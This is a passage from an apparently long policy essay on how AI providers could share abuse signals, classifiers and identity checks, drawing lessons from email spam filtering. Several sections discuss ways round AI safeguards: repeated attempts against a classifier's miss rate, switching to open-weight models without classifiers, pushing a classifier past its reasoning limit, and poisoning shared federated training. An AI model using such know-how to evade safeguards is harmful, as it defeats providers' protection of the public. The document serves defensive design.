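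Sellers responded by trying to keep investigators out. Some pharmacies demanded photo identification from new customers, and one spammer complained that only about 10% of orders were now going through. Other sellers disguised drug sales as groceries or cosmetics. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* adds that the companies processing these payments shared blocklists of suspected test buyers, so pooling signals is evidently useful to both sides.

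McCoy and colleagues measured what happened to the sellers, not how much spam people received. Their results still suggest targeting whatever takes the abuser longest to replace.

### Proving who sent a message

Email originally let anyone put any sender's name on a message. Three standards now make this harder:

- **SPF** lets the owner of a domain publish which servers may send its mail.
- **DKIM** adds a digital signature, which shows that a domain vouches for the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts.
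- **DMARC** checks that the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the sender the reader sees. It also lets the domain's owner ask other servers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

Since February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo have required all three from anyone who sends their users about 5,000 or more messages a day. Other conditions include an easy way to unsubscribe and a complaint rate below 0.3%, according to EmailCloud's *2024*. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* explains that Gmail may slow down mail that breaks a rule and return an error code identifying the problem.

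An earlier, looser requirement had already reduced unauthenticated mail to Gmail users by 75%, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). The new rules cut unauthenticated mail by a further 65%, or 265 billion fewer messages in 2024, according to Google figures in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. That is a reduction of about 0.7 billion messages a day, compared with the nearly 15 billion that Gmail blocks daily.

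Much of this drop probably came from legitimate senders who set up authentication, so it doesn't show how much spam disappeared. Valimail, which sells authentication services, saw 2.5 million domains add the necessary records in the first 60 days of 2024. A spammer can also buy a domain for a dollar and authenticate it.

Authentication shows who is responsible for a message, but not whether anyone wants it. It still helps filters assign a good or bad reputation to the right domain. It could also prevent mistakes like those of the three blocklist operators that listed innocent domains after researchers forged those domains' names.

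### When a single answer is enough

A spammer whose delivery rate halves may go out of business. A person who wants instructions for a weapon may need only one answer, and halving a classifier's miss rate merely doubles the number of attempts this person should expect to make. For an even chance of at least one success, the number of attempts is

*n* = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − miss rate)

The last column below assumes that the provider bans an account after ten attempts:

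| Miss rate | Attempts for an even chance | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 2 |
| 1% | 69 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 70 |

The calculation treats attempts as independent. Ten versions of the same failed trick are less likely to succeed than ten independent attempts, but an attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance. Either way, a miss rate of 0.1%, about what Google reports for Gmail, is not low enough to stop a patient attacker unless something also limits the number of attempts.

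This strengthens the case for sharing to prevent the gravest harms. Suppose six providers each miss 1% of harmful attempts and ban an account after ten. An attacker with one account at each provider gets 60 attempts and a 45% chance that at least one succeeds. If the other five providers refused the attacker as soon as the first ban was issued, the attacker would get only ten attempts and a 10% chance. Wrongful bans would spread too, so it may be better to warn the other providers to watch the user's accounts more closely.

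Fraud is more like spam, because no single missed case is a disaster. Someone who uses an AI model to write scam messages or run fake profiles has to do it many times, and each refusal makes the scam more expensive to run. A provider can reduce this kind of abuse considerably even with a classifier that misses 5% of it. Sharing classifiers would still help, for the same reasons as in email.

### Accounts and payments

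Account bans are the AI counterpart of disconnecting a host. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but that number does not show how many of the banned users came back. Spammers' recovery after each shutdown suggests that bans have a lasting effect only if new accounts are hard to get.

Some attackers can easily afford new accounts. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool against roughly thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80–90% of the work. A state-backed group is unlikely to give up because it has lost some accounts.

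Blocking payments is less effective against AI misuse than it was against spam. Shops advertised through spam had to receive card payments, which required a bank willing to take the risk. Most people who misuse an AI model only have to make a payment, and they can use a prepaid or stolen card, or avoid paying by using a free service. A provider can refuse a card that another provider has reported, but a user can replace a card far faster than a shop could replace its bank.

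People who sell jailbreaks, stolen accounts or AI-written malware do have to receive money, so the lesson from spam applies to them more directly. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) offers encouraging evidence from the leaked customer records of vDOS, a criminal service that flooded websites with traffic for a fee. After researchers and police disrupted its PayPal payments, vDOS turned to Bitcoin, but customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch. Disrupting payments probably deters casual customers more than determined ones.

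### Requests that may never repeat

Spammers have to send many copies of the same message because each copy earns so little. Dangerous requests that users write to an AI in their own words seldom recur, so shared lists help mainly with scam templates and popular jailbreaks.

When harmful requests are rare, it is hard to measure how many of them a classifier misses. Even if it catches all *n* of the real attacks in a test, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95% confidence level.

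A provider with 100 known attacks could therefore show only that its classifier misses less than about 3% of attacks like those. Six providers that pooled 100 attacks each could show a miss rate below about 0.5%. They would need about 3,000 attacks to demonstrate Gmail's 0.1%. So for weapons, rarity weakens the case for sharing lists but strengthens the case for sharing examples, which each provider could use to test its own classifier.

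### The same request from different people

An email filter can often judge a message without knowing much about its reader, since few people want advertisements for fake pharmacies. With cybersecurity requests, it matters much more who is asking. Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI believe that nearly everyone who asks AI models for cybersecurity help is a developer, student or defender, and they count refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

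Their scoring takes the purpose of a request into account. They rate the problem as medium if a model supplies a working security scanner to someone who asked to check their own code, and as critical if the user named a target. But they give no credit for a statement such as "I am a penetration tester", because anyone can type that, just as anyone could put a false sender's name on an email before authentication.

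Verified access for AI users works roughly like authentication for mail servers. The schemes that Anthropic and OpenAI now run for security professionals tie each request to a person or company whose identity the provider has checked. A verified user can still be dishonest, just as a spammer can authenticate a domain, but has more to lose by abusing the access. Spammers can start again under a new name for a dollar, but Anthropic makes this harder for attackers by requiring small testing firms to have existed for at least a year.

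Gmail's rules for bulk senders have two features that would suit AI providers. The rules apply only above a certain volume, so ordinary people don't have to do anything. A provider could likewise ask for identification only when someone wants high-risk help. Gmail also tells senders which requirement they failed, whereas OpenAI's support staff cannot explain a failed identity check.

Dual use weakens the case for a shared service that classifies requests from their text alone, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. It strengthens the case for sharing proof of identity, since one identity check could serve several providers, each of which would still decide what to allow. Dual use matters much less for prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware.

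### Models that run without a classifier

The recipient's email provider runs the spam filter, so a spammer cannot avoid it by choosing different software. A person who misuses AI, by contrast, chooses which model to use and therefore which safeguards apply. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a classifier and train it to refuse less.

In September 2026, Oathout and colleagues sent 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse to six models. Another AI model judged whether each answer was meant for attack and specific enough to use:

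| Model | Share of prompts that got a usable answer |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring model, which was open-weight | 44% |
| Every closed frontier model | Under 16% |
| The two best closed models | Under 1% |

Scale AI sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in showing the need for it. The test also measured whether a model would answer, not how much the answer would help a skilled attacker. But the gap is large, and it limits what closed providers can achieve by sharing. If they all matched the best two, an attacker could still turn to the open-weight model.

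How much this matters depends on what open-weight models can do. They may already be good enough for ordinary malware or scam messages, in which case a shared classifier for closed models would mainly inconvenience people who follow the rules. The case for sharing is much stronger for tasks that only the strongest closed models can help with, because blocked users have no alternative until an open-weight model can do the same. According to the UK AI Security Institute, leading models completed 9% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later.

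A phishing message written with an unrestricted model must still get past the mail provider's filter, which can block it whichever model wrote it. Someone can use instructions for a weapon without sending them through another provider's filter, so the safeguards on the model matter much more in that case.

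## How can providers pool signals and still decide separately?

A mail operator can use evidence from other organisations without letting any one of them decide whether a message is spam. The operator's filter assigns points to each piece of evidence, adds them up, and compares the total with a threshold the operator sets. AI providers could use one another's reports and classifiers in the same way.

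### Points from several sources

SpamAssassin comes with default points for hundreds of tests. Its developers run the tests on large collections of sorted mail, and a program then looks for the points that produce the fewest errors. With the default threshold of 5, they aim for about one false positive in 2,500 legitimate messages. These are some of the points for a server that uses both blocklists and a learned filter:

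| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| The sender is on Spamhaus's CSS list | 3.335 |
| The sender is on PSBL, another blocklist | 2.7 |
| The message links to a domain on Spamhaus's domain list | 2.5 |
| The sender is on SpamCop | 1.347 |
| The learned filter is almost certain that the message is legitimate | −1.9 |

Suppose a charity emails receipts to its donors, and CSS has listed its server by mistake. The listing adds 3.335 points, but the learned filter classifies the receipts as legitimate and subtracts 1.9, so they score 1.435 and arrive. A second false listing, on PSBL, would raise the total to 4.135, still below the spam threshold of 5. A third, on SpamCop, would raise it to 5.482, and the receipts would count as spam. Three false listings are more likely than they may seem, because one careless mailing can hit several operators' spamtraps. Real spam tends to trigger several tests.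 For example, a message that comes from a server on CSS and links to a listed domain gets 5.835 points from the two listings, although neither would be enough alone.

The charity does worse if one list carries more weight. Danami's mail server add-on by default adds 8 points if the sender is on ZEN, the combined Spamhaus list that includes CSS. The receipts then score at least 8 − 1.9 = 6.1, so one mistaken listing makes them spam at the usual threshold. SpamAssassin's own defaults long avoided this. In *DNS Lookups in MD*, McGrail (2007) was replying to someone who had pointed out that no default rule scored 5 or more, apart from those for a test message and the operator's own blocklists.

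Danami's add-on is based on one from Spamhaus, which overrides some of SpamAssassin's default points, according to Spamhaus' *spamassassin dqs*. Spamhaus therefore supplies the evidence and also suggests how much it should count. An operator can still change the points, or set them to zero to ignore a list, according to Apache. The operator can also raise the threshold for marking mail as spam. The SpamAssassin manual calls a threshold of 5 "quite aggressive" and recommends 8 or 10 for internet providers.

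Weights don't help if one source can add points repeatedly. In 2019 FreeBSD.org, home of an open-source operating system, added rules from Spamhaus's commercial partner to its spam filter, Rspamd. One rule, worth 7 points per match, wrongly matched several times in the same message and added as many as 63 points. Alfieri (2019), in *Spamhaus Technology contributions to Rspamd ruleset*, quotes an administrator's complaint that this was causing "a fair amount of email to be rejected". A limit on the total points from each source would have limited the effect of the mistake.

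An AI provider could start with something like this, where the points are invented and the threshold is 5:

| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| The shared classifier flags the request | 3 |
| The provider's own classifier flags it | 3 |
| Another provider has reported the account | 2.5 |
| The user is a verified security tester | −2 |

If only the shared classifier flags a student's question, the provider answers it. If both classifiers flag it, the total is 6 and the provider refuses. A verified tester's status lowers the total for the same question to 4, so the provider answers. But the provider would not want a tester's status to cancel out a flag on a request for help with a nerve agent, so it needs separate points for each kind of harm. It may also let a single classifier block requests involving the worst harms.

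The provider should also be careful with evidence that lowers the score. SpamAssassin subtracts only 0.001 points for a valid SPF record, because its developers expect spammers would quickly set up valid records if it subtracted more.

The right weight depends on what else the provider uses. A listing on Spamhaus's SBL is worth 2.596 points on a server without a learned filter and 0.141 on a server with one, presumably because the two mostly catch the same spam. Weights also need regular checks. In 2009, weekly tests kept finding spam from senders on DNSWL, a shared list of trusted senders, and SpamAssassin's *Temporarily Reduce DNSWL scores for 3.3.0 release* (2009) proposed giving the list less weight. DNSWL's highest rating subtracted 8 points at the time and now subtracts 5.

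### Rules for running a shared list

Points limit what a bad list can do, but someone still has to run the list well. Levine set technical rules for this, and Lewis and Sergeant (2012), in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*, added rules for operators. Most of them have a counterpart for a shared classifier:

| Rule for a blocklist | Requirement for a shared classifier |
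|---|---|
| Always list the test address 127.0.0.2 and never list 127.0.0.1, so that users can check both | For each kind of harm, always flag one test prompt and never flag another; providers send both every few minutes |
| Publish the criteria for listing and removal, and follow them | Publish the policy with borderline examples, and flag nothing outside it |
| Disclose how aggressive the list is | Publish false positive rates and any deliberate safety margin |
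| Record the reason for each listing, without exposing spamtraps | Return the rule and the classifier's version with each flag, without details that help attackers |
| Let listings expire unless the abuse continues | Let reports about accounts and addresses expire, and retest old rules |
| Answer removal requests within two days if possible and seven at most, and never charge for removal | Meet the same deadlines for disputed flags and reports, also free of charge |
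| After a fault, delete all doubtful entries and tell users | Go back to the previous version and tell every provider what went wrong |
| Announce a closure at least a month ahead, never list everyone, and keep the domain | Announce a closure, then return an error that software cannot mistake for a verdict, and keep the web address |

A mail server that checked the two test addresses could have detected several of the failures in email's history and stopped using those lists. Osirusoft and ORDB ended up listing every address, including 127.0.0.1, and SORBS ended up empty, without 127.0.0.2. Test prompts are weaker evidence, because a classifier can get two familiar prompts right and still fail on everything else. Providers would need a large set of test prompts that changes regularly, as well as the two fixed prompts that show whether the service is working at all.

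Lewis and Sergeant also recommend that many lists remove an address on request, without asking why. A list with fast detection will soon relist a real spammer, so a wrong removal does little harm, and a wrongly listed sender is cleared immediately. The same policy could work for reports about IP addresses that send scam prompts, but it would be reckless for reports about someone banned for seeking help with a weapon, because that person may need only one more answer.

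These rules are voluntary, and some blocklists still charge for removal. But software developers can pressure list operators through their default settings. SpamAssassin's inclusion policy allows a list to be turned on by default only if the list passes tests and its operator applies the rules uniformly and takes no payment for removal. The operator must also never return deliberately wrong answers, even to users who send too many queries. An industry body that recommends a shared classifier could set similar conditions.

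Lewis and Sergeant tell mail administrators who use a list that "responsibility for filter decisions remains ultimately with you". An AI provider that refuses a request because of a shared classifier should likewise be accountable for the refusal.

### One model with many policies

Providers that share the gpt-oss-safeguard classifier can define harm differently, because each supplies its own written policy. The model returns a conclusion and its reasoning, and OpenAI lets developers decide "how, if at all" to use them. A provider can be stricter by rewriting its policy or by acting on more of the classifier's verdicts.

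Providers can share policies too. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) presents policies on six subjects, including graphic violence, dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay. OpenAI encourages developers to adapt them and describes them as a starting point, not a guarantee of safety. If many developers copy the policies unchanged, they will all inherit any gaps in the wording.

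A local policy cannot fix what the model fails to understand. If the model does not recognise a chemical's trade name or cannot read a certain code, it will miss the same requests under every policy that does not mention that name or code. The model may also handle some policies worse than others. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that classifiers of this type performed worse on custom policies, and proposed adding examples of moderated dialogue to their training. Each provider therefore has to test the model with its own policy rather than rely on the developer's results.

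Providers that want more independence can combine the shared model with a local one, as some mail services do, or exchange advice instead of verdicts. In *Advancing Distributed Moderation*, a 2023 discussion about decentralised social networks, Emelia Smith proposed a service for exchanging advisories and recommendations rather than just blocklists. An AI provider could receive a notice that several companies have seen a particular jailbreak, then choose its own response.

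### Do different classifiers catch different attacks?

A second classifier helps less if it tends to miss the same attacks as the first. If the two miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attacks, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then

chance that both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Take two classifiers that each miss 5% of attacks and wrongly flag 0.4% of harmless requests. The table compares independent mistakes with a correlation of 0.5 for both kinds of mistake:

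| When the provider blocks | Missed / wrongly flagged, independent | Missed / wrongly flagged, *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier, when it flags | 5% / 0.4% | 5% / 0.4% |
| When either of two flags | 0.25% / 0.8% | 2.6% / 0.6% |
| Only when both flag | 9.75% / 0.002% | 7.4% / 0.2% |

When mistakes are correlated, blocking on either flag halves the misses instead of cutting them by a factor of 20, and it still raises false positives by 50%.

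Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards of different kinds around two older open-weight models. They attacked each safeguard separately with 100 harmful requests, adapting the attack to that safeguard. On the main model, attacks succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard and 3% of the time with a guard model, a separate language model trained to classify prompts and answers. One other safeguard reduced success to 65%, and the remaining five made no clear difference, so the seven layers amounted to little more than the guard model alone.

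Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured whether the safeguards failed on the same requests. Without the guard model, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, mainly because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. No pair was clearly above that level. The safeguards' failures were therefore far from independent, but the experiment could not show that any two safeguards shared a particular weakness.

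Testing safeguards one at a time also overestimated how well they would work together. Wherever the comparison was precise enough to tell, the combined safeguards let more attacks through than the separate results predicted. They also refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with a predicted 60%. They would refuse a smaller share of ordinary traffic, since the harmless prompts came from collections designed to provoke wrongful refusals. The guard model let through 19% of a second kind of attack, compared with the earlier 3%, even though the second kind had a thirtieth of the computing budget.

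Only one of the seven was a full guard model, so these results don't settle whether guard models from two companies would miss the same attacks. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, offers some encouraging evidence. They put a classifier that needs little compute in front of one that needs much more, and blocked only what both flagged. This cut compute more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy. Sometimes the pair did slightly better than the second classifier alone, because the first screened out many of the second's false positives. But nobody attacked the pair directly, and an attacker who fools the first classifier never reaches the second.

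Extra classifiers can also add delay. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) compared several types of safeguard and found that none was best at catching abuse, allowing harmless requests and responding quickly all at once. One, NeMo Guardrails, took about a second per response on average. Providers can run two classifiers at the same time, which limits the delay to that of the slower one, or start with a quick check so that only the few requests needing a second check are delayed further.

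OpenAI sometimes runs its reasoning classifier while the user is reading the answer, and steps in if the classifier finds a problem. This spares the user a wait, and is reasonable for a long conversation that might turn into fraud. It is riskier for conversations about weapons, because the user may have read what they needed before OpenAI steps in.

### Updates and outages

Providers can limit the damage from a faulty update by installing it at different times. Suppose six providers each handle 10 million requests a day, and a new version of their shared classifier wrongly refuses an extra 1% of requests. If all six install it at once and take a day to notice, they refuse 600,000 harmless requests. If one provider first tries it on 5% of its traffic for a day, that provider refuses 5,000. The SpamAssassin project also tests new blocklists first, and normally adds them to the defaults only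 in a major release so that existing users can choose whether to adopt them.

When attacks move quickly, delaying updates lets more of them through. Spamhaus claims that its real-time service catches up to 42% more spam than its free public servers, mostly because the public servers get updates a minute later. Spamhaus has a commercial interest in that figure, but it suggests that providers should send out some updates faster than others. A single list entry can go out immediately because it affects one sender and is easy to delete, while a new model should go out in stages because it can change the answer to any request. When a dangerous jailbreak appears, providers could block the exact prompt within minutes and retrain the classifier over the following days.

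Each provider also needs a plan for when a shared service stops responding. An hour's outage would affect about 417,000 of its 10 million daily requests. Answering them all unchecked would give attackers a reason to bring the service down, and refusing them all would shut down the provider's own product during every outage. A better fallback is a small classifier on the provider's own servers. If it flagged 5.5% of requests, as the first check in Anthropic's system did, the provider could refuse those roughly 23,000 requests or send them to a weaker model, and answer the rest.

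The same plan has to cover a service that responds without giving a verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) used gpt-oss-20b, the general model behind the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, as a classifier at high reasoning effort. In about 20% of cases, it hit its length limit before reaching a verdict. A provider could retry those cases with less reasoning, then use its local classifier if that fails. Treating them all as harmless would let attackers look for prompts that make the classifier reason past its limit, and treating them all as harmful would mean refusing about a fifth of users' requests.

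SpamAssassin already separates errors from evidence in this way. When Spamhaus returns an error code because it has blocked the querying server, SpamAssassin adds only 0.001 points to the message's spam score, which has practically no effect.

### Sharing signals without conversations

Email filters can fingerprint more than message text. Spamhaus's add-on computes hashes of attachments, links and email addresses and looks them up in a list of known bad ones. Spamhaus estimates that this list raises detection by only about 0.3% to 1%. AI providers could do the same with malicious files, account details and jailbreaks that people copy word for word.

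A hash hides a long document well but an email address poorly, because anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash each one and look for matches. Providers can prevent outsiders from doing this by mixing a secret key into the hash, but any member with the key can still test guesses. Providers therefore also need to limit how many lookups each member can make and what members can do with a match.

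To catch new wording as well, providers could train a common classifier without pooling their conversations. In this method, known as federated learning, each provider trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters. A coordinator averages the changes:

new parameters = old parameters + (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) ÷ *n*

where *d*ᵢ is the change from provider *i*. The conversations never leave the providers, although the changes can reveal something about them. The main drawback is that the coordinator cannot inspect the examples behind a suspicious change. With six providers, a member that multiplies its change by six gets its full effect on the common model. The coordinator can limit the size of each change, but small poisoned changes may still get through.

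### The four degrees of sharing compared

These ratings are judgements based on the email record and the AI experiments so far:

| What providers share | Speed of learning | Exposure to poisoning | Correlated failure | Privacy | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Indicators** | Minutes for known abuse; no help with new wording | A false entry usually harms one user or sender and is easy to delete | Low if a match only adds points; high if it blocks alone | Good with fingerprints, except for details that others can guess | Good: the provider can trace a block to an entry |
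| **Data** | Slow: each provider has to retrain | One bad example can affect several classifiers, but each provider can screen it | Moderate: classifiers may share gaps in the data | Poor with real conversations, better with synthetic ones | Mixed: the provider controls its classifier but can rarely trace a mistake to an example |
| **Model** | Depends on when each provider installs updates | A backdoor reaches everyone who installs that version | High for the model's blind spots, lower for mistakes in local policies | Good: conversations stay with the provider | Divided between the developer and the provider |
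| **Service** | Fastest: one update reaches everyone | A backdoor reaches everyone at once, but so does the repair | Highest, and includes outages | Poor: the operator sees the text it checks | Weak, unless the operator gives reasons and handles appeals |

How a provider uses the shared part can matter more than which row it is in. A shared service that adds at most 3 points to a local score, with a local classifier ready to take over, leaves more of the decision to the provider than a list that blocks every match. The provider should record how many points came from each source. Greenhost's records of this kind revealed the false Spamhaus server in 2013, and an AI provider could use similar records to tell a wrongly refused user whose mistake it was.
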